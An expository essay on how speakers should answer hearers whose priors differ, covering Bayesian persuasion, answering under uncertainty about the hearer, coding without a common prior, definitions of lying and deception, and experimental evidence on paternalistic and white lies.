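In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician (the speaker) wants a bureaucrat (the hearer) to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat puts in effort equal to the benefit she expects.

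| Benefit | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The politician expects a benefit of 1.1 and the bureaucrat expects 1.7, so he expects a full investigation to reduce her effort from 1.7 to 1.1 on average. He can expect to raise her effort by instead commissioning a pilot study that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, her effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, she rules out that value and her effort rises to 1.83. She gives the second result a probability of 0.6, so she expects her effort to still average 1.7. He gives it 0.9, so he expects an average of 1.8.

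He expects the study to move her opinion further from his, on average. The theorem of Kartik and colleagues doesn't apply here, because "not 1.5" groups the lowest benefit with the highest, so the results can't be ranked in the same order as the benefits. In effect, the study is the kind of bet that Aumann wanted to rule out, in which two people with different priors each think the terms are fair or better.

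Alonso and Câmara prove that for almost every pair of priors, some investigation raises the speaker's expected payoff, provided that there are at least three possible worlds, the hearer's action depends only on her expected value of some quantity, and the speaker's payoff changes smoothly with her action. This is true even when he wants the opposite of what she wants, and even when no investigation would help him if they shared a prior. If he only wants her to take a higher action, and gains less from each further increase, an investigation helps him exactly when some possible result would raise her action and he thinks that result more likely than she does.

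With only two worlds, he may have no such result. If he only wants the hearer's probability to be high, and his own is lower than hers, he expects any test to lower hers. The general finding also doesn't establish how much he can gain. The politician's carefully chosen study raises expected effort by only 0.1, and a real study would cost money and could rarely isolate the middle case so neatly.

If a speaker wants what the hearer wants, and some investigation would reveal the actual world, he can do no better than to commission it, because she will then take the action that is best for both of them. An investigation that reveals less can be worse for him than none. If the friend in the three-world example had let her listen to his call to the bank, the chance of success he gave her before dialling would have dropped from 0.85 to 0.65.

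### Evidence for something the hearer had ruled out

All these results assume that the hearer hasn't ruled out any world the speaker considers possible. *Hide or Surprise?* (Galperti 2015) gives a rule for a hearer who has ruled out some of those worlds. She keeps her prior as long as the evidence is consistent with at least one world she considers possible. If the evidence rules out all of them, she picks a new prior that allows for the evidence and conditions it on that evidence. In one version, she has a list of fallback priors and picks the first one that allows for the evidence.

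In Galperti's example, a lawyer (the speaker) wants a judge (the hearer) to award as much as possible. The damage was $0, $1, $2 or $3, and the judge wants to award the exact amount. The lawyer gives these amounts probabilities of 0.35, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10. The judge thinks only $0 and $2 are possible, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and her fallback prior is the same as the lawyer's. The lawyer commissions an investigation and must disclose the result.

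Suppose the result shows that the damage was either $1 or $2. The judge had already ruled out $1, so she becomes certain that it was $2. The lawyer can design the investigation so that this result nearly always arises when the damage was $1. He has told her nothing false and withheld no result, but she awards twice the true damage. Galperti calls this hiding a world.

He can also surprise her. If the result shows that the damage was $1 or $3, it disproves her theory, and she turns to her fallback prior. She will then consider awarding $3, which she would never have done before. The lawyer's best plan combines the two methods:

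| Plan | Expected award, by the lawyer's prior |
|---|---|
| No investigation | $0 |
| Always disprove her theory when it is false | $1.50 |
| Never disprove it | $1.60 |
| Disprove it in some cases and hide the rest | $1.80 |

Under the last plan, he gives up some chances to pass a $1 damage off as $2. In those cases the result shows "$1 or $3", just often enough that she considers the two equally likely and awards $3. In general, Galperti finds that a speaker gains from surprising a hearer when, for some belief he might reach, her response to the surprise is better for him than the best he could get by hiding every world he still considers possible.

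The friend looking for the wallet has no reason to hide evidence this way, but he could do it by accident. Suppose he knows someone handed the wallet in at a museum, which the hearer has ruled out because she is sure she never went there. If he cautiously says "It's in the library or the museum", she will be certain it is in the library. Galperti (2019), in *Persuasion*, notes that people are often reluctant to give up their view of the world, and a vague but true answer lets her keep hers. He has to show her something that rules out both the café and the library. If that leaves only the museum, she will go there, but if it also leaves a theatre, her choice depends on a fallback prior that she has never had to use and that he may not know.

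## What should a speaker say who does not know the hearer's prior?

To choose the right partial answer, a speaker has to predict how the hearer will react to it, so he needs to know her prior. Benz and van Rooij assume that he knows it, but they admit in their conclusion that this is "highly artificial". They doubt that dropping the assumption would change their theory much, and Benz had already worked without this assumption in 2004.

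### Pairing worlds with hearers

In the 2004 model, the speaker is uncertain about the world and about the hearer. He gives a probability to each pair (w, h), where w is a world and h is a prior that she might have. If a(A, h) is the action that a hearer with prior h takes after answer A, then the answer is worth

EUₛ(A) = Σ Pₛ(w, h) · u(a(A, h), w), summed over all pairs.

The speaker still works backwards from the hearer's choice, but he now predicts her reaction for each prior she might have and averages the results. He must still be certain that the answer is true.

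Suppose again that the wallet is in the café, the library or the bank, and the speaker has learned by phoning the bank that it isn't there. He gives the café a probability of 0.7 and the library 0.3. Finding the wallet adds 1 to utility, and any trip subtracts 0.2. The hearer can go to the square, where she can search both the café and the bank, or to the library. She can also stay at home, because the bank would send her the wallet if it had it. By the speaker's probabilities, the expected utility is 0.5 for going to the square, 0.1 for going to the library and 0 for staying at home.

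He can truthfully say "Not in the bank" or say nothing. He knows she leans towards either the library or the bank, but he doesn't know which.

| Her prior | Café | Library | Bank | If he says nothing | If he says "Not in the bank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the library | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | square, worth 0.5 | library, worth 0.1 |
| Leans towards the bank | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 | home, worth 0 | square, worth 0.5 |

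If she leans towards the library, he should keep quiet, because she goes to the square in the hope that the bank has the wallet. If she leans towards the bank, she stays at home because of the same hope, so he should tell her about the call.

The example needs a third action because, with only two, the speaker can choose which worlds to rule out without knowing the hearer's probabilities. The friend who had phoned both the bank and the post office could therefore say "Not in the post office" to any hearer, as long as the hearer's prior was not itself a clue to where the wallet was.

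### Van den Berg's delivery

Sometimes the hearer's beliefs are a clue. In Benz's newspaper example, the passer-by learns nothing about the two shops from the delivery man's name, van den Berg, but knows that the tourist can.

To put numbers on this, suppose that only one shop has the newspapers. The tourist knows which shop van den Berg serves and that another driver serves the other, but not who drove today. She thinks each driver equally likely. The passer-by considers two pairs possible, each with probability 1/2:

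- the station has the newspapers, and she knows that van den Berg serves the station;
- the Palace has the newspapers, and she knows that van den Berg serves the Palace.

If he says nothing, she has an even chance of choosing the right shop. If he mentions van den Berg, she goes to the right shop in both cases, so the answer is worth 1. His own probability for the station stays at 1/2. If he had averaged her possible beliefs into one, with van den Berg equally likely to serve either shop, he would have concluded that the name was useless to her.

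Her memory of the drivers' routes might be wrong. If it is right with probability t, mentioning the name is worth t, and he should mention the name whenever t is above 1/2.

Benz calculates the value of a question by the same method. Before asking, the tourist assigns a probability to each pair of a world and a speaker's belief state. For each pair, she works out what the speaker would say and what she would then do, and she averages the payoffs using these probabilities. Asking this passer-by raises her chance of success from 1/2 to 1.

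### Average success and the worst case

Let r be the probability that the woman who lost her wallet thinks it is most likely in the bank. The speaker expects silence to be worth 0.5(1 − r) and "Not in the bank" to be worth 0.1(1 − r) + 0.5r, so he should speak if r is above 4/9.

But he may have no good way to estimate r. He can instead find the lowest value each answer could have across all the priors he thinks she might hold, and choose the answer whose lowest value is highest. Silence could be worth as little as 0, and "Not in the bank" is worth at least 0.1, so under this worst-case rule he should speak whatever r is.

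The result changes if the library is further away and the trip there lowers the payoff by 0.4. Both kinds of hearer react as before, but the speaker now values a trip to the library at −0.1, which is worse than staying at home.

| Cost of library trip | r | Average if silent | Average if he tells her | Better on average | Better in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.20 | silence | full answer |
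| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.40 | full answer | full answer |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.05 | silence | silence |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.35 | full answer | silence |

In the last row, the worst-case rule makes him keep quiet to avoid a loss of 0.1 that he thinks unlikely, and this lowers his average from 0.35 to 0.125. That is a lot to give up for caution unless he has no idea what r is. He might do better to ask her what she thinks first. He could then secure 0.5 whichever prior she has, so when r is 0.25, asking raises his average by 0.125.

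If the speaker can't exclude any prior, the worst-case rule always permits the full answer. After that answer, the hearer might hold any probabilities over the worlds in K, the set of worlds he considers possible. After a vaguer truthful answer she might hold any of the same probabilities, since she might have given the extra worlds no weight, but she might also hold others. A vaguer answer can therefore lead to every action that the full answer can, and perhaps to worse ones. Silence was the better choice in the last two rows only because he had narrowed her prior to two possibilities.

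Hu and Weng (2018), in *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, reach a similar conclusion about a speaker who is trying to persuade. Full disclosure is optimal if he shares a prior with the hearer, knows nothing about her private information, and judges his options by their worst-case outcomes.

With so many possible hearers, though, the worst-case rule often rates the answers equally. Suppose the library trip costs 0.4 and she might also be certain that the wallet is in the library. She would then go there whatever he said, so the worst case of both answers is −0.1. He can instead compare the answers by *regret*, which is how much less an answer achieves with a given hearer than he could have achieved had he known her prior. If she is certain, his regret is zero, because no answer would change what she does. His greatest regret is 0.5 if he is silent and 0.6 if he tells her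 about the call, so he should be silent.

These rules cause no difficulty for a speaker with decisive knowledge, because the full answer leads every hearer who hasn't ruled out K to an action the speaker thinks best.

### Persuading an unknown judge

When the speaker's interests differ from the hearer's, his uncertainty about her prior can protect her. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, considers a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He has to plan an investigation before he knows which judge will hear the case, so he evaluates each plan by how well it would work if the judge held the prior that is worst for him.

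In a simple version, the judge convicts if she thinks guilt at least as likely as innocence, and the investigation always incriminates a guilty defendant. If her prior for guilt is 0.3 and the prosecutor knows this, he can design the investigation to incriminate 3/7 of innocent defendants as well, and she will still convict everyone it incriminates. If he knows only that her prior is at least 0.2, he has to reduce that share to 1/4, because a judge with a prior of 0.2 would otherwise acquit everyone.

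When there are many degrees of guilt, the effect can be the opposite. The prosecutor hedges by seeking convictions in more kinds of case, with a lower probability in each. Kosterina finds that some judges then convict defendants who are completely innocent, which would never happen if the prosecutor and the judge had a known, shared prior. The judge is still better off if the prosecutor doesn't know her prior than if he knows it exactly, but making an ignorant prosecutor more ignorant can hurt them both. *Persuasion without priors*, which uses the regret rule, finds that a little uncertainty makes the speaker more truthful, but that with more uncertainty he may lie more often than he would with none.

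### How priors settle what a sentence means

So far the speaker has only had to predict what the hearer would do with a sentence whose meaning was clear. But the hearer may also use her prior to decide what the speaker means. Most people who hear "John killed the secretary" picture a deliberate murder with a knife or a gun, though the sentence doesn't specify this. "John caused the secretary to die" suggests something less usual, such as working her to death.

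Benz and van Rooij derive both readings from backward induction by treating interpretation as a decision. The hearer guesses which world the speaker has in mind. Both get 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong, minus a small amount if he uses a longer sentence. The short sentence is true in both worlds, and each longer one is true in only one. "Caused to die" corresponds to the longer sentence that specifies the unusual case.

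Suppose the hearer gives murder a probability of 0.9 and overwork 0.1, so she guesses murder when she hears "killed". The speaker scores 1 if she guesses correctly and 0 if she doesn't, and loses 0.05 for using a longer sentence. If he knows that it was murder, he scores 1 with "killed" and 0.95 with a longer sentence. If he knows that it was overwork, he scores 0 with "killed" and 0.95 with "caused to die". Once she understands how he chooses, she can raise her probability of murder from 0.9 to 1 when she hears "killed".

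Now suppose that she has heard for years about the long hours in John's office, and gives overwork a probability of 0.8. The speaker saw John fire the gun. He thinks that she gives murder 0.9, so he says "John killed the secretary". His statement is true, but she falsely concludes from it that John worked the secretary to death. If she also assumes that he knows her prior, she becomes certain that he meant overwork, because she thinks he would have used a longer sentence for a shooting.

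Strangers can easily make such mistakes. Benz and van Rooij note that what counts as a typical killing depends on time and place, and differed between the Wild West and Roman Italy. If the speaker thinks the hearer will take "killed" to mean murder with probability s, the short sentence is worth s to him. He should spell out what happened unless s is above 0.95. Under the worst-case rule, he should spell it out if any prior she might have would lead her to misread him.

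### Coding messages for an unknown prior

Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *Compression without a common prior*, work out how many extra bits a message needs to be understood when speaker and hearer have different priors. The speaker gives each possible message m a probability p(m) of being sent, and the hearer gives it q(m). The speaker doesn't know q, but he knows that p(m) and q(m) never differ by more than a factor of α.

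If they had the same prior, they could number the messages from the likeliest to the least likely, and he could send just the number. This takes on average no more than

H(p) = Σ p(m) · log₂(1/p(m)) bits,

a quantity called the *entropy* of p. But the method is fragile. If she ranks the messages even slightly differently, she may misread every one.

Juba and colleagues propose a scheme in which the speaker and hearer share a dictionary. The dictionary assigns every message a random string of one bit, another of two bits, another of three, and so on. Many messages share the same short string, just as a short sentence can have many meanings.

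1. The speaker finds the shortest string for his message m such that, by his own prior, m is more than α² times as likely as any other message with that string.
2. He sends that string.
3. The hearer looks up all the messages that have it and picks the one she thinks likeliest.

She always picks the right one. If m′ is any other message with the same string, then

q(m) ≥ p(m)/α > α · p(m′) ≥ q(m′).

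The hearer's prior may make m less likely than the speaker's does by a factor of α, and m′ more likely by the same factor. The speaker can therefore safely use a string that m and m′ share only if he thinks m more than α² times as likely as m′. In the secretary example, a speaker who gives murder 0.9 and overwork 0.1 thinks murder nine times as likely, so he could use a shared string if α were below 3. The hearer who gave overwork 0.8 differed from him by a factor of 8, which is above that limit.

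To see how long the strings must be, note that fewer than α²/p(m) other messages are likely enough to cause confusion. Each additional bit halves the chance that any one of them has the same string as m, so about log₂(α²/p(m)) bits are usually enough. Averaged over his messages, the length is at most

H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits.

Every doubling of α therefore adds two bits to the bound, however many possible messages there are. *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (Braverman and Juba, 2018) shows that a speaker who accepts a small probability ε of being misunderstood needs at most log₂ α + log₂(1/ε) + 1 bits beyond the entropy.

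| α | Extra bits with no errors, at most | Extra bits with 1% errors, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.6 |
| 16 | 10 | 11.6 |
| 1,024 | 22 | 17.6 |

By these bounds, tolerating a 1 per cent error rate saves bits only once α is above 50.

Juba and colleagues asked whether log₂ α extra bits are enough without errors. Braverman and Juba prove that some pairs of priors require nearly 2 log₂ α. In their hardest case, there are roughly α² possible messages, and the speaker nearly always sends the same one. The hearer has a list of roughly α messages that she thinks likely, which includes the speaker's message. About log₂ α bits would be enough to pick it out from her list, but he doesn't know what else is on it. To avoid errors, he has to distinguish his message from all α² possibilities. If she could tell him when to stop, the extra length would fall to about log₂ α or less.

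The speaker and hearer could also try to agree on a prior before the speaker sends anything, but *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors* (2012) points out that this would be too wasteful for a single message. According to Braverman and Juba, the known schemes without a shared random dictionary need far more extra bits, and the number grows with the entropy.

Juba and colleagues think their scheme resembles ordinary language more closely than standard codes do. A speaker uses the shortest expression his audience will understand, and allows for a larger α when he writes for readers outside his field. Ambiguity helps make this efficient. If every string had only one meaning, some of a million possible messages would need about 19 bits, even if the speaker and hearer were both certain beforehand which message was coming.

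They acknowledge that their model treats all misunderstandings as equally bad. "You would be lucky to get him to work for you" can be high praise or a warning, and an employer who misreads it may make an expensive mistake. Confusing two kinds of praise would do little harm. A speaker who cared about the hearer's decision would use extra words where a misreading would change it.

The scheme ensures that the hearer knows which message the speaker meant, but she may not believe it, and if she does, she may still draw a different conclusion from it than the speaker does. For example, if the friend's message is "Not in the bank" and the woman leans towards the library, she can decode the message correctly, believe it, and go to the library.

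## When is a true answer misleading, and may a speaker lie for the hearer's good?

After the friend phoned the bank, each of his two truthful answers was misleading by one definition. "Not in the bank" was misleading judged by his own beliefs, and silence was misleading judged by the beliefs the woman would have had if she had known about the call. To compare these answers with the lie about having seen the wallet, we need to separate what he says, what she comes to believe and what she then does.

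### Lying, deceiving and misleading

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2020) defines lying and deception for a speaker who knows the actual world w. For every set A of worlds, the speaker can send a message whose accepted meaning is "the world is in A".

- A message that means A is a *lie* given w if w is not in A. It is true if w is in A, and it is the *whole truth* if A contains only w.
- A message m is *deceptive* given w if there is another message n after which the hearer would give w a positive probability, and her beliefs after m are a mixture of her beliefs after n and some beliefs ρ that give w no probability at all.
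- A message is *damaging* given w if another message would have led her to an action with a higher payoff in w.

If μ(· | m) stands for her probabilities after she hears m, the condition for deception is

μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ, with 0 ≤ p < 1 and ρ(w) = 0.

Under Sobel's definition, whether a message is a lie depends only on its accepted meaning, not on the hearer's reaction or the speaker's motive. Some philosophers add that a liar must intend to deceive. Sobel leaves this out and cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay (1981). They wrote eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether he meant to deceive. Readers most often called a statement a lie in the four stories where the speaker believed it was false.

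Lying and deceiving can occur separately. A letter of recommendation may contain inflated praise that deceives no one because everyone knows to discount it. A speaker can also deceive with true statements by choosing which ones to make.

Benz defines "misleading" in terms of actions, as Sobel defines damage, but Benz uses the speaker's beliefs where Sobel uses the actual world. The two are nearly the same if the speaker knows the actual world. Sobel proves that when both people want the same outcome, no message in equilibrium is damaging, because the speaker would gain by switching to a better one. But the friend doesn't know where the wallet is, so anything he says might damage her.

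We have to adapt Sobel's definitions to apply them to him. "I saw it in the café" is plainly a lie, because he knows he saw nothing. "It's in the café" is less clear. It isn't a truthful answer in Benz's model, because he isn't certain of it. But he thinks it is probably true, and Sobel describes a lie as a statement the speaker believes is false. The two-world model can't distinguish the sentences, since both rule out the library and nothing else.

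If the wallet is in the café, the friend's claim to have seen it there leaves the hearer with a true belief about where the wallet is and a false belief that he saw it. In a more detailed model, whose worlds include what he saw, the claim would count as deceptive wherever the wallet is, because it would lead her to rule out the actual world, where he did not see it.

Silence needs a different adjustment. When the friends have the same evidence, some statement would always have left her with more accurate beliefs than silence does: "It's in the café" if the wallet is there, and "It's in the library" if it isn't. By Sobel's definition his silence is therefore deceptive, although he has no idea which statement to make. It seems fairer to compare what he says only with answers he could truthfully give. His silence is then not deceptive when they have the same evidence, but it is after he has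 phoned the bank. Her probabilities for the café, the library and the bank are then

(0.2, 0.3, 0.5) = ½ · (0.4, 0.6, 0) + ½ · (0, 0, 1).

Half of this mixture is what she would believe if he told her about the call, and the other half is certainty that the wallet is in the bank, though he knows it isn't there. The equation holds whether the wallet is in the café or the library, so he can be sure his silence deceives her.

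Any truthful answer splits up in this way if it leaves open a world that the speaker has ruled out and the hearer hasn't. For a hearer who updates literally, whom Sobel calls credulous, only the full answer is free of deception. This is too strict for ordinary conversation, because the passer-by who knew that both shops had Italian newspapers and mentioned only the station would count as deceiving the tourist. Sobel concedes that his definition may cover too much, and links it to damage only for hearers who have exactly one useful action in each world. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines, an omission is deceptive only if it has a material effect on the consumer. By that test, the passer-by didn't deceive the tourist, but the friend's silence about the bank is still deceptive because it changes where she goes.

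The table applies the definitions to both wallet examples. Its last column uses the beliefs the hearer would have if she knew everything the speaker knows.

| Situation | What he says | A lie? | Deceptive about the wallet? | Misleading by his beliefs? | Misleading by her informed beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same evidence | "I saw it in the café" | yes | only if it is in the library | no | yes |
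| Same evidence | nothing | no | no | yes | no |
| He has phoned the bank | "Not in the bank" | no | no | yes | no |
| He has phoned the bank | nothing | no | yes | no | yes |

Benz describes a misleading answer as one that may lead the hearer to a suboptimal action. In his formula, an answer is misleading if it might lead her to an action she would not take after the full answer. The description and the formula agree when speaker and hearer share a prior, but here they disagree in all four rows. The full answer can never mislead anyone under the formula, but judged by the speaker's beliefs, it misleads in both situations and the lie doesn't.

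### Whose probabilities should measure the harm?

The lie raises the hearer's chance of finding the wallet by 0.6 according to the speaker's probabilities, but lowers it by 0.4 according to the hearer's own. Once the wallet turns up, they will know whether the lie saved her a wasted trip or caused one.

A theory of what the speaker should say naturally uses his own probabilities, since he has no others to act on. As a general rule, though, this permits anyone to lie to anyone who disagrees with them. Suppose both friends have lost their wallets, which they left together in the same building, and each has to collect their own. If both are honest, he goes to the café and she goes to the library. If both lie for the other's good and are believed, he goes to the library and she goes to the café. Exactly one of them finds their wallet in either case, so the lies together achieve nothing, even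 though each friend approves of their own lie and regrets the other's.

If we judge by the hearer's probabilities, the speaker should always give the full answer. After hearing it, she takes the action that is best by her own informed beliefs, so by those beliefs no other answer could do better. The proof is the same as in the shared-prior case, with the hearer's probabilities in place of the speaker's, and it doesn't require the two to agree about anything. The conclusion also holds before he makes the call. By her prior, she has a 0.7 chance of success if she goes to the square without hearing from him. If he will report whatever the bank says, her chance rises to 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.8, although by his prior the same policy lowers her chance.

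Judging the lie by its actual outcome favours neither person, but nobody knows the outcome when the speaker has to answer. It also excuses a reckless liar who happens to be right. Another standard is how often the wallet would be in the café in cases like this one. If that fraction is f, the lie raises her chance of success by 2f − 1. An outsider who gave the two friends' opinions equal weight would put f at 0.55, so the gain would be only 0.1. So the speaker could be right that the café is the better choice and still greatly overrate the benefit of lying, which he puts at 0.6.

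This matters if lying has any drawback. A speaker who weighs a gain of 0.6 against some harm to the friendship may well decide to lie, even though an outsider who weighs a gain of 0.1 against the same harm would tell him not to.

### An argument for the benevolent lie

The friend might defend his lie like this:

1. The lie will get her to go to the café, and nothing he can truthfully say will.
2. His opinion about where the wallet is is more reliable than hers.
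3. The lie will not damage her trust in him by more than it is worth.
4. She would agree to it if she understood the situation.
5. So he may lie to her.

The claim about getting her to the café is true if they have the same evidence and she believes what he says. It is false if she expects him to bluff, or after the call to the bank, when silence would get her there just as well. The other claims are harder to establish than they look.

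### Does the speaker know better?

The friend's probability of 0.8 expresses his confidence that the wallet is in the café. It doesn't show that he is a better judge than she is, since she is equally entitled to cite her 0.3. He needs independent evidence that he is the better judge, such as a good record of finding lost things, but she has already taken his record into account. So he has to claim that he is better than she is at judging both where the wallet is and what his record shows.

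People who overrule someone for that person's own good do not seem to check this very carefully. In *What Motivates Paternalism*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) had 303 people in Cologne decide which options another person could choose from. Each option combined a payment that day with a payment six months later. One menu offered nothing now and €15 later, €2 now and €12 later, or €4 now and €2 later. The deciders had no money at stake in the other person's choice. They could advise against an option or write a message, so they did not need to remove an option just to express an opinion.

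On average, they removed the least patient option 32.7 per cent of the time, the middle one 11.6 per cent and the most patient one 5.1 per cent. About 38 per cent never removed anything. Those who set stricter limits were more convinced that limits helped.

The deciders' own choices explain much of this. More patient deciders forced more patience on others, and people overestimated how many others would choose as they did. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the interventions were misguided even by the deciders' own aims. But the deciders did respond to what the other person wanted, and were stricter with people who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than with those content to be impatient.

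*Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) reports a similar finding for people who could limit how much risk others took. They imposed waiting periods in addition to a cap because they believed that, with more time, the average person would take less risk and come closer to what they themselves considered ideal. This resembles the theorem that each of two people with different priors expects new evidence to move the other toward their own view.

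These people disagreed about patience and risk, which are at least partly matters of taste. Whether the wallet is in the café is a question of fact, so the friend's view could in principle be right in a way that theirs could not. But like them, he is tempted to think that any sensible person would reach the same view as he did.

### Does trust survive?

A lie told out of kindness doesn't always reduce trust. *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) used a trust game, in which players decide whether to pass money to someone who may not return it. *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018) reports in its summary of that work that people were more likely to pass money to someone who had told a helpful lie than to someone who had told a harmful truth. They trusted the liar's good intentions more but trusted the liar's integrity, meaning commitment to principles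 such as honesty, less.

An adviser needs both kinds. The woman never doubted that her friend wanted her to find the wallet, but she may be less willing to believe him the next time he says he has seen something.

Suppose that on some later occasions he will know where a lost object is, and that without his help she would have an even chance of finding it. Her trust is then worth 0.5 on each occasion. Suppose also that she discovers his lie only if the wallet isn't at the café, and that she then never believes him again. He puts the chance of discovery at 0.2, so he expects to lose 0.1 per later occasion and thinks the lie is worthwhile if there will be fewer than six. The outsider who puts the chance that the wallet is at the café at 0.55 expects a gain of 0.1 from the lie and a 0.45 chance of discovery. This outsider would advise against lying if there were even one later occasion, because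 the expected loss of 0.225 would exceed the gain.

The speaker's confidence therefore distorts his calculation by making the lie look both more useful and less likely to be discovered, because he expects the wallet to be where he says it is.

### Would the hearer agree to it?

She wouldn't agree to the lie at the time, because by her probabilities it does her harm. The friend could reply that she might have agreed in advance to a policy of lying to her whenever he is confident that she is wrong.

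A hearer has reason to accept a policy of benevolent lies about facts only if she thinks the speaker is usually right when they disagree. But then she also has reason to follow his honest opinion, so he usually doesn't need to lie. An exception is someone who expects to be unable to follow good advice when the time comes, perhaps because she panics easily, and who asks a friend beforehand to say whatever will get her to safety. Even then, the lie works only if she doesn't remember the request when she hears it.

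*Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) reports experimental evidence, from seven studies with 2,260 participants, on how people react when they find out that someone lied to them for their own good. They call a lie *paternalistic* if the liar means to help but has to assume what is good for the other person.

In the first study, which Lupoli describes, 192 people played a game about a coin toss. A computer sent each of them a message, supposedly from another player, saying how the coin had landed, and they then chose heads or tails. They learned only afterwards whether the message was true, and which prize came with a correct choice and which with a wrong one. The sender had known all of this, and the sender's payment didn't depend on the result.

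Some participants earned two lottery tickets for the wrong choice and one for the correct choice, so the wrong choice was clearly better for them. For others, one choice gave a 50 per cent chance of $1 and the other a 25 per cent chance of $2.25. People in an earlier test had liked these two gambles about equally, so a sender who lied had to guess which the participant would prefer. Participants then rated the sender's moral character from 1 to 7.

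| Effect of the lie | Rating of an honest sender | Rating of a lying sender |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets where the truth earned one | 3.99 | 4.54 |
| One gamble in place of another | 4.94 | 3.62 |

The advantage of lying in the first row fell just short of statistical significance, but the penalty in the second row was large. According to Lupoli and colleagues, people doubted that paternalistic liars meant well, felt the lie violated their autonomy and thought the liar had misjudged their preferences. They disliked the lie even when it got them the outcome they preferred, and explaining the liar's good intentions removed only some of the harm. Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie* reports the conclusion that people who can't be sure of another person's preferences may do best to avoid even well-meant lies.

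The wallet lie doesn't fit either row. The friend knows what the woman wants, so he makes no assumption about her tastes. By his beliefs the lie helps her as clearly as a second lottery ticket would, but by hers it does harm. The participants in the coin game knew the odds of each gamble, so once they had seen the prizes, they had no reason to disagree with the sender about the facts. If people resent a lie that swaps one gamble for another of about equal appeal, they may well resent one that they think at least halved their chances, though they might forgive it quickly if the wallet turned out to be in the café.

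### Respect for the hearer's judgement

So far, the objections allow a lie if the speaker really is more reliable, trust survives and the hearer agrees. Another objection is that the choice is hers, since it is her wallet and she asked her friend only for information to help her decide. Lupoli notes that philosophers from Kant to Sissela Bok have opposed deception because it imposes the deceiver's view of the world on someone else. On this view, the friend wrongs her even if she finds the wallet, because he has treated her opinion as an obstacle, although she had the same evidence as he did and, as far as anyone can show, weighed it just as carefully.

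The usual reply is a case with higher stakes. Suppose the two friends are in a burning building with two staircases. He thinks the left one is safe with probability 0.99. She has seen the same smoke but puts the probability at 0.3, and is about to run to the right one. Few people would blame him for shouting, falsely, that he had just come up the left staircase. The danger outweighs any harm to their friendship, and they have no time for discussion.

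But higher stakes multiply the harm he expects to prevent and the harm he will do if he is wrong by the same factor. They are a good answer to the objection about trust, and perhaps to the one about respect, but they don't make his opinion of the staircases any more reliable. We forgive him partly because we assume that someone who is 99% sure has noticed something she missed. If he has, they have different evidence, and shouting what he noticed might work as well as lying.

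Many people also seem to dislike lying in itself. In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2012) distinguish *altruistic white lies*, which help the other person at the liar's expense, from *Pareto white lies*, which help both. In their experiment, one player told another the result of a die roll, and both could earn more if the second player then guessed the result wrong. A large fraction of participants were reluctant to tell even a lie that helped both players, though some were willing to tell one that hurt them a little and helped the other player a lot.

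Those who told the truth may not have done so to avoid lying, since a player who expects the other to disbelieve him can lead the other to guess wrong by telling the truth. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies* reviews later experiments that used other tasks, such as reporting a die roll or the number of problems solved. Most also found some reluctance to tell lies that help both people, but at least two didn't.

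Because the two friends share a payoff, the friend's lie would be a Pareto white lie by his own probabilities, but it would hurt them both by hers. The experiments leave out this complication, because the player who considered lying knew for certain what the lie would do.

### Is it better to mislead than to lie?

After phoning the bank, the friend can get the woman to the square either by saying nothing or by falsely claiming to have seen the wallet in the café. By his probabilities, both options give her a 0.7 chance of success and leave her with a false belief. Many people would feel much more comfortable saying nothing.

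One defence of the feeling that lying is worse than misleading is that a hearer shares responsibility for what she infers. A liar states the falsehood himself, but someone who misleads with a true statement relies on her to infer it. Jonathan Adler examines this argument in *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating* (1997), which asks whether we are right to treat lying as the worse offence. But conversation would be impossible if hearers didn't draw such inferences. The driver who concludes that the garage is open is doing what the passer-by expects, so it would be odd to blame her if he had known it was shut.

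Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), argues that misleading is in general no better than lying. In one of her examples, a man wants to kill a guest who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks, he tells her truthfully that he didn't put any peanuts in the food. His careful wording does not seem to make the murder any less bad. Saul allows exceptions for special settings such as courtrooms, where it is the lawyers' job to ask the follow-up question. She also accepts that a person's preference for misleading over lying may tell us something about their character.

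The follow-up question matters outside court too. If the friend will stay silent but won't lie, the woman can ask, "Have you heard from the bank?" He can't truthfully say no, and if he refuses to answer, she will guess why. She can get the full answer whenever she thinks to ask. If he is willing to lie for her good, asking won't protect her. So she has a reason to prefer a friend who only withholds things, even if a particular silence harms her as much as a lie would. The guest with the allergy had no such protection, because she didn't know to ask about the oil.

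The friends with the same evidence can't use this distinction, because the speaker has nothing to withhold. He could still try a misleading truth, such as "I was at the café today, and I'd look there." This suggests that he saw something, but the hearer was with him all day and would know he hadn't. If she hadn't been with him, the remark would work as the lie does, and Saul's argument would apply to it.

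### An experiment that would test the argument

None of these experiments gives two people the same evidence, different priors and a shared goal. The senders in the die and coin games knew the facts. Ambuehl and colleagues studied disagreement about how patient people should be. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) comes closer because it examines whether policymakers leave better-informed people more freedom, but it deals with differences in information rather than priors.

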